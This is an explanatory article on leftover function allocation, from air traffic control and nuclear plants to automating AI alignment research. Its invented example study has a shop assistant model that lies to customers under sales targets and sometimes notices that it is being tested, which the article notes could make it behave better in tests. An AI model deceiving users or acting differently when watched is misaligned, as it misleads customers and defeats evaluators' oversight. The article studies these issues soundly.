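# Leftover function allocation: automating what can be automated and leaving people the rest, from control rooms to AI alignment research

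## Dividing work between people and machines, and what alignment research consists of

Leftover function allocation is a way of dividing work in which designers automate every task they can and leave the rest to people. It is one form of function allocation, which means deciding which tasks in a system people do and which machines do. Psychologists and engineers have studied function allocation since 1951, at first for air traffic control and later for factories, cockpits and nuclear power stations. It is now also relevant to artificial intelligence, because AI companies want AI systems to do much of the research on whether people can trust AI systems.

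### Functions and who performs them

A function is something that has to happen for a system to reach its goal. This is roughly the definition in the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012) from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants. The document uses a nuclear plant as an example. One of the plant's goals is safety, which requires removing heat from the reactor, so heat removal is a function. The plant can perform it by feeding cool water into the reactor's circuit while bleeding hot water out. This takes a pressure-relief system, which contains a valve that a person or a machine has to open. The function is defined without specifying which, and function allocation is the process of deciding.

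The NRC places three arrangements between manual control and full automation. Under shared operation, a machine handles some aspects of a function and an operator, the person on shift who runs the plant, handles the others. Under operation by consent, the machine takes control when the operator tells it to, and the operator watches it closely. Under operation by exception, the machine runs by itself except in predefined situations that require a person to act.

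Speed is one reason to choose a machine. If a pump stops and the plant must respond within seconds, an operator will probably not notice and act in time. Work that needs knowledge and judgment goes to people. So does some work that a machine could do well, when doing it keeps operators aware of the plant's state or keeps them from getting bored. The NRC cautions that decisions made one at a time may each make sense but together produce a job whose demands interfere with one another. It therefore expects a company applying for a licence to describe the operators' entire role. It also warns that automating one part of a plant can change how well the staff perform functions that seem unrelated to it.

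### How operators became monitors

Research on dividing work between people and machines began with the problem of crowded airspace. In the late 1940s, many aircraft from widely separated places needed the same runway at about the same time, and heavy traffic occasionally caused delays of several hours. The Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning new equipment for American air traffic control, paid for a study of the human side of the problem. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), the psychologist Paul Fitts, who edited the report, and nine colleagues asked the basic question, "What should men do and what should machines do?" Engineers were already answering it without meaning to, because people who decide to build a machine for some operation have usually assumed that it will do the work better, faster or more reliably than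 a person. In 1951, there were few rules for judging whether that assumption was correct.

Fitts and his colleagues described four possible futures. Control might become fully automatic, with no operators. It might be automatic, with people monitoring the machinery to check that it worked properly and standing ready to step in. People might perform certain critical functions while semi-automatic machinery did most of the work. Or people might stay in charge, with better displays and computers to help them.

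The group worried most about having people monitor machines. People who sit for long periods with little to do become inattentive and bored, and sometimes fall asleep. Even a monitor who is awake when the equipment fails may react badly, because nobody can make intelligent decisions about air traffic in an emergency without knowing where the aircraft are and where they were shortly before. The group proposed having machines monitor people instead, for instance with equipment that would prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

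The group could cite the psychologist Norman Mackworth's experiments as evidence for its point about attention, but it described some of its other statements about human capacities as little better than informed opinion. It also conceded that people did successfully monitor electrical substations. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, warned in the foreword that readers might dispute the view that people are extremely poor monitors.

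Most later writers instead remember the report for its list of eleven things that either people or machines do better. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, argue that this is unfair to the report. They point to a passage, written decades before computers made such problems common, in which the group foresaw that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some skill at flying by hand.

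Process plants such as chemical works and power stations, where material flows through the equipment continuously, took the course that Fitts and his colleagues had advised against. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the job that automation typically left to the operator, which was to check that the automatic system was running correctly and, if it was not, to call a more experienced colleague or take over. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a computer has no time to do this, and acts on whatever the displays show at that instant.

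Bainbridge cited Mackworth's laboratory finding that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Automatic alarms help, but then someone has to notice when the alarms stop working. Computers made monitoring harder still, and Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible. A computer may weigh more variables than a person can, and do it faster, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If the designers installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgment should prevail when the two disagree.

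How to divide work between people and machines is an open question again in the nuclear industry. NRC staff expect new reactors to be highly automated, and in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025) they write that many advanced designs may reach an adequate level of safety without any human action, partly through physical effects. In large water-cooled reactors, for example, the nuclear reaction already slows as the reactor gets hotter. The main technical basis for the agency's guidance on function allocation dates from 1983 and describes the operator's change from continuous controller to supervisor as a recent effect of technology. The staff now doubt that methods from that period suit machines that rival people at tasks once thought uniquely human.

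### Alignment research and the wish to automate it

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and to find out whether they do. Researchers try out training methods, build tests for bad behaviour such as lying, deliberately try to provoke it, and look inside models for signs of it. They depend on such indirect measures because nobody can safely put an advanced AI system where it could do serious harm and wait to see what it does, as *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out.

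AI companies want AI to do much of this work because they are short of people and, increasingly, of time. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026) that they have far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave another reason in August 2026: safety research has to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

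An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that carries out alignment research with little human help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe agents they built to do this. Each agent searches the literature, proposes a way to train a particular fault out of a model, trains the model for about half an hour, receives a score and tries again, continuing for up to two days. Chen and colleagues envisage people choosing or building the tests that produce the score, and refining the most promising methods afterwards.

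The ambition is older than these agents. Jan Leike, who was then co-leading an OpenAI team trying to align AI systems far more capable than people, explained it to Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He pictured AI taking over one type of task after another across the whole team, rather than replacing employees one by one, while people concentrated on the remaining types. He wanted AI to do 99 or 99.9 per cent of the tasks. When Filan asked whether the human team would still have a job, Leike answered, "then we just do the rest of the work".

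Arithmetic explains the appeal of such high percentages. If AI does a share *a* of the work in almost no time, the same staff can produce 1/(1 − *a*) times as much research, which is ten times as much at 90 per cent, a hundred times at 99 and a thousand at 99.9. This holds only if the remaining work takes people no longer per study than it did before. The gain is smaller if those tasks were always the slow ones, or if they become slower because the people doing them no longer know the rest of the study.

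### One study in eight tasks

An imaginary study illustrates the division of work. A company has built a model to answer customers' questions for online shops and wants to know, before release, whether the model deceives its users.

1. Choose the question. "Deceive" could cover lies, flattery or convenient silence. The researchers settle on lies: does the model state something it knows to be false when it has a reason to?
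2. Design the test. They write 400 conversations in which a customer asks about a product and the shop's own notes, which the model can see, mention a fault. In half of the conversations the shop has also told the model to meet a sales target. In a separate check, with no customer present, the researchers ask the model what the notes say.
3. Write the code. A program has to feed the conversations to the model, store the answers and mark each one as honest or not.
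4. Run it. Someone starts the program, watches for crashes and repeats the conversations that failed.
5. Read the transcripts. A researcher reads every answer that the program marked as a lie, and a sample of the others. Some of the "lies" turn out to be misreadings of the notes. In a few conversations the model remarks that the customer seems to be part of a test.
6. Analyse the numbers. After corrections, the model lied in 36 of the 200 conversations with a sales target and in 4 of the 200 without one, or 18 per cent against 2. The difference is 16 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 10 to 22.
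7. Judge what the result shows about the model in real use. Real shops may press the model less crudely than the test did, in which case 18 per cent is too high. A model that can tell a test from a sale may behave better in the test, in which case it is too low.
8. Decide whether to rely on it. The company has to settle whether this study, together with whatever else it knows, is a good enough basis for releasing the model, and someone has to answer for the choice.

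Some mistakes in these tasks take much longer to notice than others. Broken code often crashes or produces absurd output within minutes, but a wrong judgment about real use may not become apparent until customers have used the model for months, if ever.

The tasks are also harder to separate than a numbered list suggests. Bowkis and colleagues observe that work that looks mechanical involves many small judgment calls. Whoever automates a search for bad behaviour still has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct the test environment and how to interpret a given exchange. In the shop study, whoever writes the marking program decides what counts as a lie. People also use what they learn in one task to do the next. The researcher who read the transcripts knows that the model sometimes suspected a test and will consider that when judging what the 18 per cent means, while a colleague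 who sees only the percentage may not.

In 2023 Leike divided alignment research into two kinds of work. The first was ordinary machine-learning engineering, which included implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results. The second was everything else the research required, from choosing a research direction to deciding what to try next. He expected general progress in AI to automate the engineering anyway, so he thought alignment teams should work on automating the rest. Under that plan, choosing the question for the shop study and writing its code are both candidates for automation.

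### What remains for people, and whether they can do it

For an experienced researcher, writing the code, running it and analysing the numbers are mostly routine, meaning that the tasks are frequent and well understood, and the researcher soon finds out whether they were done well. Routine work can still take skill. Reading transcripts is less clearly routine, because a researcher may do it every day and seldom learn whether a particular reading was right.

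Residual tasks are the tasks that people still do after automation. If the company hands an AI agent everything from designing the test to analyzing the numbers, the residual tasks are choosing the question, judging what the result shows and deciding whether to rely on it. Residual tasks can also be easy, such as pressing a button once a week to renew the agent's access to the company's computers because the agent cannot renew it itself.

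If AI companies automate all the alignment research they can, what work will remain for people, and will people still be able to do it well? These two questions need separate evidence. What remains depends on what AI agents can do, what they cost, and what work companies or governments choose to reserve for people. How well people do that work depends on their skill, their knowledge of the particular case, and the time they have.

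Reserving a task for a person does not ensure that the person can do it. The company could leave the release decision to a senior researcher who has not read a transcript for a year. Fitts and his colleagues saw the same problem with a controller on standby for emergencies, who cannot take over without having followed the traffic. Agents might, however, come to judge a model's behaviour in real use better than any person does, and a decline in human skill would then matter less. Before relying on them, the company would need some way to establish that they judged better.

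## The leftover principle and the two kinds of task it leaves

Leftover function allocation, also known as the leftover principle, has three steps. Designers list the tasks the system requires, automate every task a machine can do at an acceptable price, and assign the rest to people. For the shop study, they would ask whether an AI agent could do each of the eight tasks and what the agent would cost. No step requires them to ask whether choosing the question, judging the result and deciding on release add up to a job that a person can do well.

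Engineers worked this way before the practice had a name. Later writers quote a defence of it by Alphonse Chapanis, one of the nine colleagues who wrote the 1951 air traffic report with Fitts. Chapanis published it in 1970, in a book chapter on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Erik Hollnagel, who studies safety and human work, reproduces the passage in a chapter for Sandom and Harvey's *Human Factors for Engineers* (2004). Chapanis wrote that the nature of engineers' work and the economics of modern life lead them to automate every function they can. He defended this, although he knew that many specialists in his own field had written against it. He argued that machines do a great many things faster, more reliably and with fewer errors than people, and that human labour is expensive, so it was "reasonable to mechanize everything that can be mechanized".

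Robert Bailey's textbook *Human Performance Engineering* (1982) named the practice leftover allocation. Bailey distinguished it from comparison allocation, which gives each task to the person or machine that does it better. Leftover allocation gives a task to the machine even when the machine can only do it passably and a person can do it well.

### Why engineers automate what they can

The steam engine illustrates Chapanis's point about reliability. A person once had to adjust the steam valve by hand to keep an engine at a constant speed. James Watt's engine adjusted the valve with a device that had two balls on a spinning shaft. When the engine sped up, the balls swung outward and partly closed the valve, and when it slowed down, they sank and opened it again. As Hollnagel explains in Sandom and Harvey, such a device responds to smaller changes than a person can, and it does not get tired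 or distracted.

In *Automation Should Be Like Iron Man, Not Ultron*, a column in Communications of the ACM, system administrator Thomas Limoncelli argues that automating the easy cases also teaches engineers how to automate harder ones. He once belonged to a team that looked after hundreds of computers running thousands of virtual machines, or simulated computers. When a computer broke down, someone had to move its virtual machines elsewhere, try simple remedies such as switching it off and on, order a repair, and later return it to service. The team wrote a separate tool for each task and used the tools by hand for some time before writing software to decide which tool to run. After that, alerts to whoever was on call fell from once or twice a day to less than once a week.

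Limoncelli nevertheless warns against the leftover principle. The work that remains gets harder and rarer, he argues, while people do not get any cleverer, so an employer who follows the principle far enough will need impossibly smart staff. On his own team, however, automating the easy work sometimes made the hard work easier. With fewer tasks to think about, the team re-examined the most technically demanding one, a recovery procedure that risked losing customers' data to avoid restarting a virtual machine. Customers cared much more about their data than about a quick restart, so the team replaced the procedure with an existing automated one. This is one engineer's account of his own project, and he credits its success to a design that kept the team involved and learning.

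The software also spared the team tedious work and night calls. Pilots have had a more mixed experience with automation. In *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a report to NASA, Eric Johnson of the Georgia Institute of Technology reviews evidence that automation reduced the manual effort of flying but added mental effort. Much of the added effort came from reprogramming the flight computer, and it tended to come during arrival and approach, when pilots were already busy. In a 1989 survey by the psychologist Earl Wiener, more than half of the pilots agreed that automation had not reduced their total workload. The survey recorded pilots' opinions and did not measure workload, but it suggests that the hours a machine saves are a poor guide to how much easier the job becomes.

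### A condition that automation rarely meets

In *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005), Hollnagel and David Woods, another researcher on how people work with machines, accept Chapanis's reasoning on the condition that designers automate a task only if they can guarantee that the machine will always work correctly and never suddenly need a person's help. This would require them to anticipate every situation the machine might meet. Hollnagel and Woods call the cases where designers can do so "few and far between" and suspect that there may be none. The engineer John Allspaw reprints the passage in *A Mature Role for Automation*, a 2013 post on the blog Kitchen Soap.

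Ordinary airliners do not meet the condition, as an example from Johnson shows. An aircraft descending under automatic control meets an unexpected tailwind and drifts above its planned path. The automation lowers the nose, and the aircraft speeds up. At 10 knots too fast, the message "DRAG REQUIRED" appears and the pilot has to extend the speed brakes, which are panels that slow the aircraft. If the aircraft still strays more than 400 feet from the path, the automation switches to holding a target speed and disregards the route's altitude limits. The pilot then has to tell air traffic control. So the pilot has to step in whenever conditions are not close to what the automation's designers planned for.

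*To automate or not to automate* (2023) turns the condition into a design rule for complex work where safety is at stake. Under this "cliff-edge" principle, designers hold back a machine's capabilities until it can take over the task completely. The rule would prevent sudden handovers, but it would also forbid a good deal of useful automation, such as Limoncelli's repair software. When that software met a situation it could not handle, it stopped work on the computer and opened a request for a person to look at it. That did little harm because a broken computer, unlike an aircraft on its descent, can usually wait for an hour.

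To stop for help, the machine must also detect that something is wrong. In the shop study, a marking program might misread the shop's notes, record an honest answer as a lie, and go on to the next conversation without asking for help. Hollnagel and Woods's condition is therefore stricter than necessary for work that can wait, provided the machine can recognise most of its own failures.

Hollnagel and Woods also criticize designers who follow the leftover principle for tacitly assuming that people can do whatever is left. They call this view "cavalier" because it treats people as extremely flexible machines, far better than any the designers could build. The technology's limits determine which tasks are left, so those tasks would suit human abilities only by coincidence.

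Even when a person can do each residual task, the tasks may not fit together. Johnson finds that in the cockpit they are scattered across the work, so pilots may be unsure of their overall role. Allspaw adds that people who work only with other people can settle on a speed that suits them, but someone who handles the difficult cases from an automated process has to keep up with the computer.

### The cheap and the complex

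Hollnagel and Woods divide the tasks left to people into two sets. The first set contains tasks that are too infrequent or too expensive to automate. Many of these are trivial, such as cleaning a factory floor, feeding a conveyor belt by hand or assembling a product made only in small numbers. The second set contains tasks that are too complex, rare or irregular to automate.

Some tasks stay with people because automating them would cost more than it saves. Suppose a task will come up *n* times, each time costs *h* if a person does it and *m* if a machine does, and building the machine costs *B*. Automation pays for itself if *n*(*h* − *m*) is greater than *B*. For example, suppose someone on $60 an hour spends half an hour on a task four times a year, at a cost of $120 a year. A program that costs $3,000 to write and almost nothing to run would take 25 years to pay for itself, so the task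 stays with the person. If an AI agent can write it for $100, the program pays for itself in ten months. As the cost of automating falls, fewer tasks stay with people for this reason, even if machines become no better at anything else.

Limoncelli's team had a task of this kind. It built new clusters, or groups of computers, too seldom for full automation to be worthwhile. The team later eliminated the task by writing records that listed the new computers as just back from repair, so that software it had already built for another purpose would set them up.

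Complex tasks are harder to remove in this way. Limoncelli's team left the approval of new hardware models to people because the requirements were vague and the work required improvisation. Hollnagel and Woods include, among the tasks left to people, those that designers cannot analyse or even imagine. Bainbridge similarly observed that operators get the tasks the designer could not think how to automate. No one decides to give an unimagined task to a person, because it is never on the designers' list, so it falls to whoever is there when it comes up. In the shop study, the researchers did not plan for a model remarking that the customer seemed to be part of a test. Somebody has to decide what to do about those conversations, and if an agent does the reading, somebody first has to find out that they exist.

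A few leftover tasks belong to neither set. An AI agent could easily press the button that renews its own access to the company's computers, at almost no cost, but the company does not allow it to. A law or a company's own rules may also reserve a decision for a person even if a machine could make it. Better technology can remove the cheap tasks and some of the complex ones, but a reserved task remains until somebody changes the rule.

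### Why better parts may not make a better whole

Designers who follow the leftover principle consider one task at a time. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) object to this in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They describe designers who automate every subsystem where doing so brings that subsystem an economic benefit, and leave the operator to manage the rest. Parasuraman and his colleagues accept low cost and technical capability as good reasons to automate, as long as people's performance in the whole system does not suffer. But it often does, and optimizing each subsystem does not usually optimize the whole system.

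Automation changes what people do in the tasks they keep. Hollnagel gives the example of anti-lock brakes. Better brakes would mean fewer collisions, as engineers might expect, if drivers drove as before, but drivers notice the better brakes, feel safer, and drive faster or closer to the car in front.

Automating one task can make another take longer, as some invented figures for the shop study show. Suppose a researcher spends ten hours reading the transcripts and two judging what the result shows. Handing the reading to an agent seems to save ten hours. But if the researcher then has to go back to the conversations to understand the result, the judgment takes six hours instead of two, and the net saving is only six hours. If the researcher does not go back, the company saves all ten hours, but the judgment may no longer take account of the model's suspicion that it was in a test.

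The objection applies only where one task depends on another. If software restarts the conversations that failed overnight, the researcher loses little that would have helped with later tasks, so nearly all the time saved is a real gain. Designers therefore need to know what each task contributes to the others before they automate it, and a list of tasks and their prices does not include that information.

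### Five things that "hardest" can mean

Critics of the leftover principle often say that it leaves people with the hardest work. "Hardest" can mean at least five things: hard for a machine, hard for a person, hard to check afterwards, rare, or damaging to get wrong. The table rates five tasks on each property. The ratings are rough, but they show that a task often has some of these properties but not others.

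| Task | Hard for a machine | Hard for a person | Hard to check | Rare | Costly to get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a steam engine at a constant speed | No | Yes | No | No | Sometimes |
| Renewing an agent's computer access each week | No | No | No | No | Slightly |
| Extending speed brakes when a message appears | No | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Adjusting the flow of material in a steelworks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
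| Deciding whether to release the shop model | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The leftover principle selects tasks by the first property and by the cost of automating them, so it can take difficult work away from people as well as leave it with them. Watt's device took over a task that people did badly. Renewing access, by contrast, is a leftover task that is trivial for a person. Automating everything around it does not make it harder, although the agent's work stops if the person forgets.

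The steelworks example comes from Hirose's 2020 Kyoto University doctoral thesis, *Envisioning Emergent Behaviors of Socio-Technical Systems Based on Functional Resonance Analysis Method*. Steel plants make so many product variants that staff find it hard to predict how material will move through the plant. An engineer at a steel company told Hirose that operators use a rule of thumb to improve the flow, adjusting the share of material that goes straight to the next process instead of into storage. No one could explain systematically why this works. The question was becoming urgent because many people in Japanese manufacturing with this sort of knowledge were retiring.

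Hirose built a simulation of the plant from seven functions, such as transporting material and preparing storage space, and started it with more raw material than the plant could handle. He tried the operators' adjustment at different times. When he made it before four time units had passed, the adjustment failed and several functions stayed in the most dangerous state. At four or five units, it returned the affected functions to a safe state. When he made it later, some of them alternated between better and worse states, because one process recovered and sent out more material than the available vehicles could carry.

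If the simulation is right, an operator could make the correct adjustment at the wrong moment and conclude that the rule does not work. That makes the judgment hard to check even though its consequences appear fairly soon. This is only a possible explanation, because the settings in Hirose's model rested partly on qualitative judgments about how strongly various conditions affect each function. But it shows that when a task is hard to check as well as hard to do, experienced operators may be good at it and still be unable to demonstrate that to a colleague, a successor or a designer.

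Rarity makes a task harder for both people and machines, because people get little practice at it and engineers have few cases from which to build and test a machine. But a rare task, such as setting up a new cluster of computers, need not be difficult in itself. Under the leftover principle, how serious a mistake would be doesn't determine who does the work either. An agent that could make the release decision cheaply would make it, however much depended on the answer. If companies keep that decision for people because mistakes would be serious, they are departing from the principle.

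The claim that automating alignment research will leave people the hardest judgments thus contains several claims. The remaining tasks will be hard for AI agents almost by definition, except those left to people because of cost or because they are reserved for people. The tasks may also be hard for people, hard to check, rare, and likely to have serious consequences if done wrong, but each of these further claims needs evidence.

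### An invented forty-hour week

A researcher's 40-hour week might contain 30 routine tasks of 40 minutes each (20 hours), 12 middling tasks of one hour each (12 hours) and 2 hard judgments of four hours each (8 hours). Suppose an employer automates the routine and middling tasks, which take 80 per cent of the researcher's time. For simplicity, this example assumes that the machines need no supervision.

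The employer can use the researcher's 32 free hours in different ways. The researcher could make 10 hard judgments a week instead of 2, still spending four hours on each, which is the fivefold gain that 1/(1 − *a*) gives for *a* = 0.8. Or the researcher could keep making 2 judgments and spend 20 hours on each. The employer could also cut staff, since one researcher could now make the 10 hard judgments a week that used to take five researchers.

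In every version the researcher does only hard judgments, but the results are very different. Suppose a four-hour judgment is right 80 per cent of the time and a 20-hour judgment 95 per cent. Over ten weeks, the old timetable produced 20 judgments, with 4 wrong. Ten quick judgments a week produce 100, with 20 wrong, and two slow ones a week produce 20, with 1 wrong. Ten a week is better if a correct answer is worth a lot and a mistake is easy to fix, but two a week may be better if a single mistake could mean releasing a dangerous system.

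These figures hold only if a four-hour judgment is as good after automation as before. The researcher may have learned things in the other 32 hours that made four hours enough. If the researcher now needs another four hours per case to catch up, they can make only 5 judgments a week, not 10. If they still make 10 without catching up and are right only 70 per cent of the time, mistakes over ten weeks rise from 20 to 30.

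Experience elsewhere suggests that employers will tend to ask for more judgments rather than slower ones. Hollnagel's chapter in Sandom and Harvey describes how people commonly introduce new technology hoping to gain some slack, then raise output until the slack is gone. Motorway driving, for example, would be very safe and comfortable at 1940s speeds, but better cars and roads have brought more drivers who want to go faster. Hollnagel offers this as a general observation and doesn't measure how often it holds. In the invented week, machines that finish the routine work faster can also produce more cases to judge, which adds to the pressure for more judgments. An employer who wants 20-hour judgments would probably have to limit how many cases one person may decide in a week.

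## Fitts's list and the case against allocating tasks by who is better

To give each task to whoever does it better, a designer has to know what people and machines are each good at. Fitts and his colleagues made an early attempt to list these strengths in general terms in their 1951 air traffic report. They named six abilities in which people appeared to surpass "present-day machines" and five in which those machines appeared to surpass people.

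| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing all of it |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant facts when needed | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
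| Reasoning inductively, from particular cases to a general principle | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

The group compared people only with "present-day" machines and cautioned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. Its evidence for the eleven statements was uneven, but it was good for the senses and speed. On a dark night, the human eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away. In one experiment, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight, then let them see their instruments. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft, and an autopilot would have started much sooner. The group offered no such measurements for improvisation, which it thought psychologists did not yet fully understand, or for judgment, which it called "nebulous".

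The report explained judgment mainly as a product of memory. An experienced controller in an unfamiliar emergency recalls similar ones, including some they have only heard about, and works out what to do from those. The report's summary, which counts six abilities on each side, lists "memory" where the full list has judgment.

### The human column in 2026

De Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, found that people now rated machines above humans at detection, perception and long-term memory, which make up half of the list's human column. These ratings were opinions, but De Winter and Dodou had already collected test results in which computers beat people, at least under certain conditions, at recognising faces, reading lips and answering general-knowledge questions.

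That left improvisation, induction and judgment. In 1951, a machine could try only the solutions its designer had planned for, so people were better at improvising. Fitts and his colleagues also thought a system would need human judgment to the extent that designers failed to reduce its work to set procedures. Both arguments for giving work to people depend on the machine following rules somebody wrote for it. A machine-learning program instead adjusts itself to fit many examples, and can then do things nobody has written rules for.

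Induction has changed the most. The 1951 group gave the original idea behind Einstein's theory as an example and reported that nobody had built a machine capable of induction. Sixty years later, de Winter and Dodou accepted that machine learning had brought induction to computers, but they still saw it as part of the human role in highly automated systems. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine*, also assigned inductive reasoning under uncertainty to people. These assessments are now out of date. In alignment research itself, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents use induction, with a good deal of improvisation, when they propose a remedy for a model's fault and revise it after seeing the score.

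Judgment is harder to assess. If it consists of remembering many cases and recalling the right ones, an AI model trained on a large part of everything people have written has more to draw on than any controller. But to establish who judges better, someone has to know which judgments were right. In the shop study, a panel could agree on the correct marking of 100 transcripts and score a researcher and an agent against it. But no panel knows what the 18 per cent shows about real shops, at least until the model has been in use for some time, so nobody can yet show whether the 1951 statement is still true for judgments of that kind.

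The machine column is also dated. A language model may give different answers to the same question, which the 1951 group would have considered a human failing. Developers also find it difficult to remove something specific that a model learned in training, whereas the machines of 1951 could erase their short-term stores completely. A designer using the list today would therefore have to check both columns against the specific machine and task.

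### How comparison turns into the leftover principle

Under the leftover principle, a machine gets every task it can do acceptably, while under comparison allocation it gets only the tasks it does better than a person. Invented figures for the shop study show where the two rules lead to different allocations. They give the percentage of conversations that a researcher and an agent each mark correctly, and the lowest percentage the company would accept.

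| Task | Lowest acceptable | Researcher | Agent | Leftover principle gives it to | Comparison gives it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking plain lies, this year | 85 | 95 | 90 | Agent | Researcher |
| Marking plain lies, next year | 85 | 95 | 97 | Agent | Agent |
| Marking evasive half-truths | 85 | 60 | 70 | Researcher | Agent |

This year the agent marks plain lies well enough, but less well than the researcher, so comparison keeps the task with the researcher while the leftover principle gives it to the agent. Once the agent is better than the researcher, both rules give it the task. As machines improve, this happens to one task after another, until comparison leaves people roughly the same tasks as the leftover principle would, and people keep those only because machines are not yet good at them.

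The half-truths show a weakness in both rules. The leftover principle assigns the task to the researcher because the agent cannot do it, even though the researcher does it less well. The comparison rule assigns it to the agent, which is better but still not good enough. Neither rule has a way to show that nobody can do the task acceptably and that the company should redesign the test or place less weight on the result. Critics have long complained that the list does not account for such tasks, or for those that people and machines do equally well.

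The rules are also more likely to agree when cost counts. De Winter and Dodou treat cost as an aspect of performance, alongside precision, power and speed, so a machine can be "better" because it is cheaper. For example, a caller with an unusual problem usually gets more help from a person than from an automated telephone menu. Allocating by who is better would give the call to the person if only helpfulness counted, but may well give it to the menu if cost counts too, as the leftover principle would.

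According to *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods*, designers in any allocation process have to ask whether complete automation is mandatory, for instance for safety, and whether it is achievable. If either answer is no, they have to divide the tasks between people and machines. Designers therefore still have a choice to make when full automation is possible but not required, whereas under the leftover principle they would automate everything.

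People could still have useful work even if an agent were better at everything. Suppose an agent can read 60 transcripts or write 3 tests in an hour, while a researcher can read 20 transcripts or write half a test. The researcher is slower at both, but less so at reading. Three hours of reading by the researcher saves the agent an hour, which is enough to write 3 tests. The researcher would write only one and a half tests in those three hours. If agent time is scarce, the researcher should therefore do the reading, even though it is the more routine task. This advantage disappears if the company can cheaply buy as much agent time as it wants.

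### Jordan's objection and the comparability paradox

In 1963, the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan argued that comparing people with machines was itself a mistake, although de Winter and Dodou quote him as saying that the facts in every version of Fitts's list were correct. To make the comparison, a designer has to describe both in the same terms, which tend to suit machines, such as speed and accuracy. In those terms a person is an inferior machine, and the designer will look for a better one. Jordan concluded that to the extent people become comparable to machines, a machine can replace them.

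He held that people and machines are complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible. A designer should therefore ask how the two can do the work together, rather than which is better at it. In the shop study, a marking program applies the same definition of a lie to all 400 conversations, and a researcher notices a conversation that the definition does not fit.

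De Winter and Dodou reply that the list does not reduce people to machines, since improvisation and judgment are on it because nobody could describe them mechanically. They also treat Jordan's contrast between flexible people and consistent machines as a shortened version of the list. The second reply is good because the contrast is itself a comparison that needs updating as machines become more flexible. But it does not answer Jordan's point about design, which is that knowing whether a person or a machine does a task better alone does not tell a designer how well the two will do it together.

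*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises human engineering, the field Fitts helped to found, more broadly. It argues that the field sought from the beginning to make people perform as reliably as the machines it compared them to, with training, design and automation as the remedies. The 1951 report does not entirely support this. Its foreword endorses designing machines for people rather than forcing people to adapt to machines, and passes on a reviewer's warning that human engineering must not rely exclusively on a machine model of human behaviour.

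Fitts himself raised a more awkward problem in 1962. If psychologists understood how a person performs a function, he wrote, they would have a mathematical model of it, and engineers could presumably use the model to build a machine that did the same thing as well or better. The psychologist James Reason argued more bluntly in 1987 that a machine should do any task designers can describe exactly, and that only a person's ill-defined flexibility will serve for the rest. It therefore seems that people and machines can be compared only on functions understood well enough to give to a machine, where the comparison is no longer needed.

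De Winter and Dodou call the paradox fallacious because nobody could mechanically describe the abilities that the list assigned to people. But in arguing this they accept half of the paradox, because the human column becomes a list of what nobody had yet managed to describe. Fitts said much the same in 1962, when he wrote that the inability to build a machine as good as a person "simply indicates our ignorance" of basic questions in psychology.

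Machine learning undermines the other half. An AI model can now do many tasks that nobody has described exactly, so a task no longer has to be left to people for lack of a description. A company can also compare people with machines without a description, by giving a researcher and an agent the same transcripts and counting their mistakes. The comparison now depends less on being able to describe the task than on being able to tell which answers are mistakes. The foreword to the 1951 report describes finding adequate measures of performance as, in many ways, the core of this kind of applied research.

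### Objections to a fixed list of separate tasks

Many critics object that the list is static. If they mean that it is out of date, the list refers only to "present-day machines", and designers can revise the entries. The objection is stronger against the assumption that each task must belong permanently to a person or to a machine. The engineer William Rouse asked why it should, when either could often do the task acceptably. The 1951 list doesn't allow for an arrangement in which, for example, an agent marks transcripts on most days and leaves them to a researcher on the day the shops change their notes.

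Another objection is that the list treats tasks as separable. Feigh and Pritchett, in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, give the example of a pilot who flies by hand while an automatic throttle controls the engines. When the throttle changes the aircraft's speed, the nose rises or falls, and the pilot has to correct it. Similarly, two mental judgments that rely on the same information may take hardly more effort than one, so taking one away saves a person little. Hancock and Scallen (1996), in *The Future of Function Allocation*, argue that designers never know enough about a situation to describe every task in the list's terms and divide them accordingly.

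The third common complaint is that the list ignores whether people want to do the work. This is a fair criticism of the eleven statements but less fair of the report that contains them. Fitts and his colleagues concluded that human tasks should keep people active and be interesting in themselves, because people work less efficiently otherwise. They admitted that there was no simple set of rules for making a job interesting. Many designers have taken only the list from the report and so missed this advice, which they can't recover by comparing abilities one at a time.

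De Winter and Dodou's general defence is that no scientific model can include everything. They point out that more detailed models of allocation tend to apply to only one kind of system, and that researchers have tested many of them only in laboratories. That is a reason not to demand a complete list, but it does not help a designer who is allocating tasks that depend on one another, because whether the division works may depend on the missing information.

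### How automation changes the work it takes over

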